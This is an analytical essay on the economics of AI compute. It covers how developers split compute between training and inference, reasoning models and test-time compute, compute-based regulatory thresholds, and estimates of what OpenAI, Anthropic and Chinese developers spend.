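The table of equal-loss models gives an idea of how much compute is wasted when a developer misjudges demand. If a developer expects 10 trillion tokens of use, trains the 35-billion-parameter model and gets only 1 trillion, total compute is 16% above that of the best choice in the table. If it expects 1 trillion, trains the 50-billion-parameter model and gets 10 trillion, the excess is 11%. The excess is much larger at the extremes. With 1 trillion tokens of use, the 17.5-billion-parameter model takes more than four times as much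 compute as necessary, and with 100 trillion, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 2.4 times as much. A developer whose estimate of demand could be off by a factor of ten in either direction wastes little compute by overtraining moderately.

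## Why training and inference spending might come out about equal

Sizing models for expected use also changes how a developer's compute divides between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) predicts that the two amounts should be similar. It starts from the coincidence that OpenAI's figures for the two were close. Epoch AI understood Sam Altman to have said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained leading models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so a training run used as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference, and the two totals were within about 20% of each other.

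The match is looser than that. *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says* (Griffin, 2024) quotes Altman's post, which gives the figure in words. At 1.4 tokens per word, OpenAI generated 51 trillion tokens a year, or 1.7 times the training figure. Reading prompts also takes compute, and would double the total if prompts were as long as the answers. But the comparison assumes every token came from a model as large as the one in training, and OpenAI also served smaller ones. Still, the two totals were probably within a factor of ten, and Epoch AI asked why neither was far larger than the other.

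### Exchanging one kind of compute for the other

Epoch AI bases its explanation on a study it published in 2023, in which Villalobos and Atkinson examined how far developers can replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse, without changing a model's performance. They measured this tradeoff in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, so 1.2 orders are a factor of about 16.

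| Technique | Effect | Training, orders of magnitude | Inference, orders of magnitude | As factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | More training, less inference | 1.2 | 0.7 | 16 and 5 |
| Pruning | More training, less inference | about 1 | about 1 | 10 and 10 |
| Tree search | Less training, more inference | 1.6 | 1.6 | 40 and 40 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Less training, more inference | 1 | 1.45 | 10 and 28 |
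| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Less training, more inference | 3 | 6 | 1,000 and 1 million |

These are the largest trade-offs each technique allows. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is left out because there was too little data on it in 2023.

Changing the scaling policy here means overtraining. The 0.7 orders of magnitude come from the constants in the Chinchilla paper, which later proved unreliable.

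Pruning removes weights that contribute little. In the version Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer trains a network, sets the smallest 20% of its weights to zero, returns the rest to their starting values and trains again. About ten rounds leave a tenth of the weights. Each round trains fewer weights, so the rounds together take 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … ≈ 4.5 times the compute of one run. Pruning therefore raises training compute by about 0.65 orders of magnitude and cuts inference compute by about one, a better rate than the rounded figures in the table. But the data come from image networks, and the largest of them may have pruned so well because they were too big for their training data.

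Many game-playing programs use tree search. Before each move, they explore possible continuations and run the network on every position they reach. Villalobos and Atkinson tested tree search on the board game Hex. Among weak players, 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute, while among strong players, 1.1 orders of inference replaced 1.6 of training. Near perfect play, the tradeoff disappeared. The two figures of 1.6 in the table come from different levels of play.

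With repeated sampling, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the system keeps the best. If software can check every attempt, for example by running tests on a program, even a very large number of attempts can help. If attempts are hard to check, a filter has to pick a few, and its mistakes limit the gain. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in their figures for attempts that are easy to check, because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data and because accuracy levelled off on a set of mathematics problems. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a theoretical model, where extra attempts beat extra training only if the scoring of attempts is good and the task is easy enough.

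Some techniques have a larger effect when combined. In Hex, the combined range of tree search and a changed scaling policy was close to the sum of their separate ranges. Overtraining and pruning probably don't add up this way, since both save compute by making the model smaller. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save at most two to three orders of magnitude of compute, except where answers are easy to check.

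Roberts and colleagues tested overtraining together with repeated sampling by comparing models that each took 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Each model had 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token to divide among its attempts, which allows 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters but only two by one with 455 million. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the small model, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, had at least one correct attempt in 49.9% of cases. The larger model, the best of those trained at the Chinchilla ratio, did so in 27.3%. Overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks. But this way of scoring assumes that there is a way to identify the correct attempt. The experiment also fixed both budgets in advance, so it shows how to use each one well but not how to divide compute between training and inference.

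### The cheapest split

Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can cut inference compute tenfold, with no loss of quality, by using ten times as much for training. Training and inference would then take 10 units each, and the total would fall from 101 to 20. If the developer made the same trade again, training would take 100 units and inference 1, and the total would return to 101.

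Epoch AI generalises this to other exchange rates. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that β orders of magnitude more training save α orders of magnitude of inference. After a step of size t along this exchange, the total is

T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt).

At t = 0, its slope is ln 10 × (βT − αI). If T and I are already the cheapest combination, the slope must be zero, so βT = αI and

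training share = α/(α + β), inference share = β/(α + β).

A small step increases training compute by about β% and reduces inference compute by about α%. Such steps are worthwhile until the compute added to training equals the compute saved on inference.

Take α = 2 and β = 1, with 300 units to spend. Starting from 150 units each, a step of 0.1 orders of magnitude gives

150 × 10^0.1 + 150 × 10^−0.2 = 188.8 + 94.6 ≈ 283.5 units,

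which is less than 300 and almost exactly the two-to-one split that the rule recommends. From 200 units of training and 100 of inference, the same step raises the total to 314.9, and a step in the opposite direction raises it to 317.4.

The result isn't very sensitive to the exchange rate. Under the rule, the full ranges in the table put training's share of compute between 37% (for scaling policy) and 67% (for cheap checking). One total would be ten times the other only if the rate were at least ten to one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) repeats the argument and says that even a rate of five to one would leave 20% for training. The rule gives one sixth, or 17%, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

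Small departures from the best split also add little compute. If the exchange is one for one, a developer that splits its compute 70 to 30 uses only 9% more than with an equal split for the same performance. With a ten-to-one split, it uses 74% more. By this argument, developers have a strong reason to avoid extreme splits but little reason to aim for exactly half.

### When the exchange runs out

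The rule holds as long as training and inference compute can be exchanged near the point the developer has chosen, even if they can't be exchanged over many orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson counted an exchange only where its rate was better than six to one. Inside that range, the rule always puts training's share of spending between 14% and 86%, so rough parity follows almost by definition. It is harder to establish whether the point of lowest total spending lies inside the range.

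Overtraining can be used to test this rule, because the loss formula gives the rate at which training compute can be traded for inference compute at every model size. The previous section's condition for the best size is another form of the same rule. If making a model 1% smaller takes 2% more data to reach the same loss, training compute rises by about 1% while inference compute falls by 1%, so the two totals should be equal. The table applies this to models with the same loss as Chinchilla, using the refitted formula, with compute in units of 10²³ FLOP.

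| Tokens served | Cheapest model | Training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 58 billion parameters | 6.0 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 10 trillion | 34 billion | 7.8 | 6.9 | 47% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 17 | 42 | 72% |
| 1,000 trillion | 16 billion | 54 | 312 | 85% |

Training and inference compute stay much closer if the developer chooses a new model size for each level of use. If the developer served 1,000 trillion tokens with the 58-billion-parameter model, inference would take more than 99% of the compute. But even with the size adjusted, the split is equal only near 10 trillion tokens served. As use grows, each further saving takes more training, and the model in the last row would need about 58 trillion training tokens, more than any dataset in the public tracker of training data contains.

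Epoch AI's argument would most plausibly fail if developers had already used every method of saving inference compute, in which case inference could dominate spending. But developers can combine methods and may find new ones, and Epoch AI leaves open which will happen. Since 2024, the spread of mixtures of experts and distillation has given developers more room to save inference compute.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute can also depend on how well trained the model is. In the theoretical model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training improves the answers and, up to a point, makes each further attempt more useful. Until that point, a developer should train more than a constant exchange rate would suggest.

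For openly released models, the developer pays for training and other companies pay for most of the inference, so nobody minimises the combined spending on the two. *AI in 2030* acknowledges this exception but treats it as unimportant for the most capable models, because open models tend to lag behind closed ones.

### Demand, timing and the price of a FLOP

Like the overtraining calculations, this one assumes that the developer can predict demand. Epoch AI concedes that this is false in practice, but expects the totals to stay roughly similar.

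Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave demand a larger role in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A company has to order data centres a year or two ahead, so it can aim for a particular split between training and inference, but demand determines the actual split. In Amodei's simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half to earn $150 billion from customers and trains with the rest. If demand is lower than expected, the spare chips go to research and the profit shrinks or disappears. Higher demand leaves less compute for research.

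Amodei expects training to take near half of compute, "not 5%, not 95%", for a different reason than Epoch AI. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% makes the training budget only 1.4 times as large, which improves the model little. A company also needs to serve customers to earn the revenue for more chips, and it needs to keep training so that it doesn't lose those customers to better models. This argument doesn't assume that more of one kind of compute can make up for less of the other, so it could hold even where Epoch AI's fails.

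Even if training and serving a model take equal spending over its lifetime, the split at a given moment can be unequal, because a developer trains the next model while it serves the current one. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year. If the current model took 1 unit to train and takes 1 unit to serve, its successor a year later takes 4 units to train, and training uses 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the compute in use. Actual spending doesn't follow this closely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split between R&D and inference at about even.

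The last assumption is that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. It usually costs more in inference, because utilisation is lower. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training, the main stage of training on text, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP costs twice as much in inference as in pre-training.

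If a FLOP costs twice as much in inference as in training, the prediction changes for FLOP but not for money. When a 1% increase in training compute saves 1% of inference compute, a developer that minimises its total bill still spends half its money on each, but training gets two thirds of the FLOP. Chips also get cheaper over time, which pushes in the other direction because most inference happens after training. Epoch AI mentions both effects and treats them as too small to change the basic result, which seems right for a factor of two.

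### Why a larger fleet justifies a larger training run

The same exchange implies that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, derive this from two assumptions. With a given model, twice the inference compute produces twice the output, because it runs twice as many copies. And one order of magnitude more training compute saves c orders of magnitude of inference compute at the same output. Together these give

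output ∝ I × T^c.

Earlier work by Epoch AI suggests that c is around 1, with a wide margin of error. Epoch AI illustrates the case c = 1 with four models, here in units of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Model | Training | Inference | Total | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model D produces four times the output of model A for twice the total compute. Its developer runs twice as many copies, and each copy produces twice as much with the same compute.

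A developer spends the extra compute to train a better model once, but saves compute on every chip that runs it. Doubling a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes another 10²⁶ FLOP and, with c = 1, halves the inference compute needed for a given output. For a developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP on inference, this saves only 0.5 × 10²⁶, so it isn't worth doing. For one that uses 10²⁷, it saves 5 × 10²⁶, five times the extra training compute. The best training share of a given total is c/(1 + c), as under the earlier rule, so a developer whose chips double should double both training and inference compute.

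Revenue from inference can also pay for training chips directly. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt of computing capacity that costs $10 million to $15 million. Patel expects the leading companies to move a growing share of their compute to training, because better models promise higher future earnings than selling more tokens today. The formula doesn't predict this shift, since with a constant c the best share stays the same at any scale.

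Erdil and Besiroglu's formula leaves out prices, which would probably fall as output grew, so revenue would rise more slowly than output. Their argument only requires that training compute can be traded for inference compute while the ratio of training to inference stays within fixed bounds. Even then, the trade can't continue forever, because every product takes some minimum amount of compute. For example, a model needs at least about one FLOP to write an original token. Each task presumably has a level of training beyond which the model gets no better, and past that level doubling the chips at most doubles the output.

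## Reasoning models and the compute spent on each answer

Villalobos and Atkinson had to leave written reasoning out of their 2023 comparison. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a commercial model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for the extra inference compute spent on one problem to get a better answer.

Older models could also reason in writing if the user asked for it. For o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program makes successful reasoning more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, using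 64 times the compute of a single attempt. Using a scoring program to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%, which took about 16 times more compute than the 64 attempts, plus the compute for scoring.

OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, both in training and at test time. The two charts look alike, but a reader commenting on *o1 a technical primer* warns that their axes probably cover very different amounts of compute, since a developer can spend tens of millions of dollars on training once but not on every question.

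o1 improved on GPT-4o through both further training and longer answers. Differences in pre-training explain very little of the improvement. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the two models have the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capabilities index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower.

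### How many tokens an answer takes

The compute for an answer is still about 2N times the number of tokens, but the number of tokens has become much harder to guess. Chung and colleagues reported averages of 717 tokens for a conversational reply and 6,988 for a reasoning answer. OpenRouter's averages imply very roughly 96,000 output tokens for an agent's whole conversation of 112 turns. For a model with N = 100 billion active parameters, these three cases take 1.4 × 10¹⁴, 1.4 × 10¹⁵ and 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, not counting input. The answer lengths differ more than 100-fold, compared with 15-fold for the plausible sizes of an average model.

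The visible answer is a poor guide to the length of a model's reasoning. OpenAI gives users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw text, so counting the words on the screen misses most of the tokens. The length also depends on settings, such as the low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort in OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

### Exchanging training for attempts

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) published the best-known early test of this trade-off, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, a month before o1 came out. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, which they sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They then tried two ways of using more compute. In one, the model revised its own answer several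 times. In the other, it wrote many solutions while a second model scored each step, and the system kept the most promising ones.

Revising an answer worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was usually close, while harder problems needed a mix of revisions and new attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of picking the best of many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

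Snell and colleagues also compared the model with one about 14 times as large that answered each problem once. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute. Suppose the small model has N parameters and D training tokens, and would write S tokens in use if it made one attempt per problem. The larger model has M times the parameters and the same training data. The totals match if the small model writes k times as many tokens, where

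6ND + 2NSk = M × (6ND + 2NS), so k = M + 3(M − 1) × D/S.

The small model gets fewer attempts per problem when people use it more, because the saving in training compute is spread over more problems. With M = 14, it gets about 258 attempts per problem if S is 0.16 times D, 63 if S is 0.79 times D, and 16 if S is 22 times D.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on harder ones when use was light, while the larger model did better on hard problems under heavy use. On the hardest fifth of the problems, extra attempts barely helped because they seldom included a correct solution.

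The set-up favoured the small model in two ways. The 2,048 attempts used to judge difficulty don't count towards its compute budget, and the larger model got no extra attempts. The larger model was also trained on the same amount of text as the small one, although a developer following the Chinchilla ratio would have increased both size and data. The result is good evidence that inference compute can replace training compute on problems a model can already sometimes solve, but weaker evidence of how much inference compute it takes.

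A later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports a much larger effect on the same kind of problem. A model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1. By the 2N rule, the one-billion-parameter model could write 405 tokens with the compute the 405-billion-parameter model uses for one, though the model that scores the attempts also uses compute. The best strategy again depended on the difficulty of the problem and on which models wrote and scored the answers. Mathematics is a favourable case because short final answers are easy to compare. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1's scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as modest.

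How a model's attempts are selected for submission can matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI entered a version of o1, trained further on programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose the submissions, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. If a developer expects many attempts per problem, a smaller model trained for longer may be the better choice, as in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues.

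Results from more recent models give a rough estimate of how many more tokens a model needs to match one trained with more compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups published benchmark runs by training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. If each total covers the test's 198 questions once, that is about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question.

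Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million tokens is 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders. The difference is also measured in tokens, not FLOP. If both groups followed the Chinchilla ratio, the models with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters, so they would use only about 4.5 times as much inference compute as the others. The models also differ in age and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training compute.

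The gain per extra token also varied between tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per extra token as gpt-oss-20b, which took a ninth as much compute to train. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, which agrees with Snell and colleagues' findings.

### Inference inside training

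Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say where training ends and inference begins. The model generates attempts at each problem, at 2N FLOP per token, and the developer then trains it on them, at 6N FLOP per token. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation takes a quarter of the FLOP, but it takes half the chip time if the chips run at 10% utilisation during generation and 30% during training. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes 77% of the FLOP and, at the same utilisation rates, 91% of the chip time. A 6ND estimate based on the kept tokens then misses most of the compute.

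Developers can also use a system that spends a lot of compute on each answer to generate training data for one that spends less. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network could suggest a move in a single pass, but a search program that called the network thousands of times per move played much better, though slowly. DeepMind had this slow version play 25,000 games against itself and trained the network to predict its moves. The improved network then made the search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the process.

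A language-model version could use long reasoning in place of search and keep only solutions that pass a check. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a tenth. Generating the 10 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on the trillion tokens kept takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 33 times less. An estimate of the compute used to produce the new model therefore depends heavily on whether it includes generating the data.

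Published figures for training compute depend on how it is defined. The training compute in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* covers pre-training and fine-tuning of the model itself. Read literally, this definition includes reinforcement learning but excludes the compute an older model used to generate training data.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time, and the proof was ready 88 hours after the first ones started. Suppose that each wrote 50 tokens per second throughout, with 100 billion active parameters:

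10,000 × 88 × 3,600 × 50 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens,

1.6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a token count of about 130 billion output tokens, or 41 per second for each agent. This lowers the compute estimate to 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is still as much compute as 260 million chat answers of the kind Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o.

The number of parameters is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the agents' input tokens. If their ratio of input to output matched that of agents on OpenRouter, and 95% of the input was cached, they processed about five new input tokens for every output token. That raises the total to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Computing attention over long contexts would add more.

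The reported cost gives another estimate. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". At September's rental price of $3.28 an hour, $5 million buys about 1.5 million H100-hours, or 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 10% utilisation. The gap between the two estimates could mean that the model is larger than assumed, that it ran at low utilisation, or that the executives were thinking of prices, which include a margin. Willison (2026), in a blog post about the announcement, calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million of that.

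The highest training estimate in the data that Our World in Data published in December 2026 is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra:

| Estimate for the proof | FLOP | Proofs per GPT-6 Astra training run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second per agent | 3.2 × 10²² | 30,000 |
| Published output tokens | 2.6 × 10²² | 36,000 |
| Output plus uncached input | 1.5 × 10²³ | 6,000 |
| $5 million of H100 time | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1,700 |

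So even an exceptionally large amount of compute for one answer was well under a thousandth of the compute for a frontier training run. The agents used a newer and more capable model, whose training compute isn't public. Most of the spread in the table comes from uncertainty about how the model ran, because the developer took the unusual step of publishing the output token count.

The 130 billion tokens also understate the average compute needed for such a result, because OpenAI tried other problems at the same time. One of them, a related question about fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

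### Paying at every use

Ord's main argument is that a developer pays for training once, after which each additional user costs little, whereas better performance from longer reasoning has to be paid for again with every answer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute per task also means that the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Ord points out that the first AI systems to match people at a job might then cost more than the people, which would slow the systems' effect and leave time to study them.

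This also changes who gets the best answers. When ChatGPT cost about a dollar a day, rich users could not buy a better version. By early 2025 OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the setting that used the most inference compute. The Navier–Stokes proof is a more extreme case, since few mathematics departments could spend millions of dollars on one problem.

Falling prices weaken this point for any fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, at which rate a task that costs a thousand times too much becomes affordable in three to four years. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of running a broad set of tests falls 73-fold a year, though another averaging method gives 27-fold once an outlier is removed. The best available performance can still remain too expensive, because developers keep finding uses for more compute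 as each token gets cheaper.

Ord also argues that stolen or openly released weights are worth less if running them well is expensive. He suggests that smaller companies may compete more easily when less of the cost comes up front, and that governments may find it harder to track advanced AI by watching the largest data centres, because inference can be spread over many sites.

All this assumes that most new compute goes into running models. When Ord wrote in February 2025, larger pre-training runs were reportedly bringing only modest gains, and he left open whether pre-training would keep growing. It has not stalled since then, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*: the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Models have gained from both longer reasoning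 and better pre-training, so compute has shifted towards running models, but less completely than in Ord's scenario.

### Rules that count only training compute

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and was 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be above or below it depending on how someone used it. As a possible remedy, Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of long reasoning.

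The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement that relies heavily on such thresholds. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and oversight above 10²², and prohibit post-training above 10²³. The Navier–Stokes effort used more than 10²² FLOP without training anything. The hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model trained on another model's reasoning would need approval at 6 × 10²² FLOP, but it would be prohibited only if the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP spent on its data also counted.

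Ruiloba Portilla analysed these thresholds as a MIRI fellow and concluded that they remain useful, though the analysis doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's position. In every half-year of data, scores levelled off as token budgets grew. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given budget.

This analysis differs from Ord's on how far inference compute can substitute for training compute, rather than on the exchange rate. Exchanging 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute is equivalent to Ord's factor of 0.7, and the corrected figure of 1.16 is more favourable to Ord. Ord accepts that current methods reach plateaus but expects developers to move those plateaus to larger budgets, citing o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest o1 model. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that the largest useful budget has generally grown. The Navier–Stokes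 proof extends that budget far beyond any benchmark run, but it used one of the strongest models in existence, so it is not evidence that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could have done the same with more agents.

Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about Ord's other route, training on the output of long reasoning, because cheap inference makes such data affordable. Public data can't show whether developers have begun using each model's output to train the next.

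There is a more direct problem with the thresholds if training needs less compute than regulators assumed. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, and also recommends considering what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

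backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones, such as Fable, to have used more. The former White House adviser David Sacks objects from the other side. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks says that the lower threshold is about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. Even so, it would narrowly miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

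Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using pre-training loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss would reflect better algorithms, which a FLOP count misses, but neither measure captures reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic considers potentially more dangerous.

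## What developers spend on training and on inference

Desislavov and colleagues took their estimate that inference accounts for up to 90% of costs from a 2020 Amazon Web Services talk on reducing the cost of running models. The figure describes the bill of a cloud customer, who typically trains a modest model or adapts an existing one and then runs it continuously. It is a maximum rather than an average, and Amazon was selling its own inference chips at the time.

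Google and Meta published figures for their own machines in 2022. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports that inference took about three fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning and training took the rest. The figures come from one week in April of each year from 2019 to 2021. *Sustainable AI*, by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, gives a rough split of the power capacity of Meta's AI infrastructure, with 70% for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experimentation.

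The 90% is a share of spending, Google's 60% is a share of energy used, and Meta's 70% is a share of capacity, whether or not the machines were busy. Google's and Meta's figures also predate ChatGPT and cover whole companies whose models ranked search results, posts and advertisements. We can infer little from them about a company that mainly develops and sells language models. We need financial accounts for that, and a few have become public since 2024.

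### OpenAI's compute bill in 2024

OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, so its cloud bill covers almost everything it used. Press reports based on documents for investors put the year's spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. They also reported $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch AI combines the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

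This estimate assumes that OpenAI spread the cost over two years. If it used three years, R&D compute was $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections.

Only a small part of the $5 billion went on the final training runs, the ones that produced the models OpenAI released. Epoch AI puts these at about $0.5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, generated training data, and models that never came out. Most of the $0.5 billion is a single model, GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI had better evidence on the hardware than on the FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives

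63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The estimate for final runs is $130 million using all the low values and $1.2 billion using all the high ones. Final runs could plausibly have been well under or well over a tenth of R&D compute, but they were very unlikely to be most of it.

### From FLOP to dollars

For most other models, Epoch AI started from an estimate of training compute and converted it to money:

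cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The division gives the number of chip-hours. In its later study of two Chinese companies, Epoch AI assumed the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 and a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour then costs

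10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $22 million.

Across the full ranges the same run costs anywhere from $12 million to $56 million.

The study's main text assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, but the appendix describing the simulation gives 1–10%. The cost of the example doubles to $45 million at the midpoint of the first range and rises to about $100 million at the midpoint of the second, where a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs four to five times as much as one of pre-training. The discrepancy probably made little difference for models from 2024 and 2025, if reinforcement learning took a small part of their compute, but it would matter a lot for a model trained mostly with reinforcement learning.

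### MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses report R&D compute separately from inference. Most of their models are public, so outsiders can estimate the compute used in the final training runs. Epoch AI compared each company's R&D compute over a year with the training compute of models released in the year starting one quarter later, because developers pay for a model some months before they release it. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

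Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but it depends heavily on the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Epoch AI estimated at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

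According to press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. Anthropic reportedly expected a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. If the other 60% all went to inference compute, it spent $2.7 billion on inference. The two figures add up to $6.8 billion, which is also the reported total for Anthropic's cloud compute that year.

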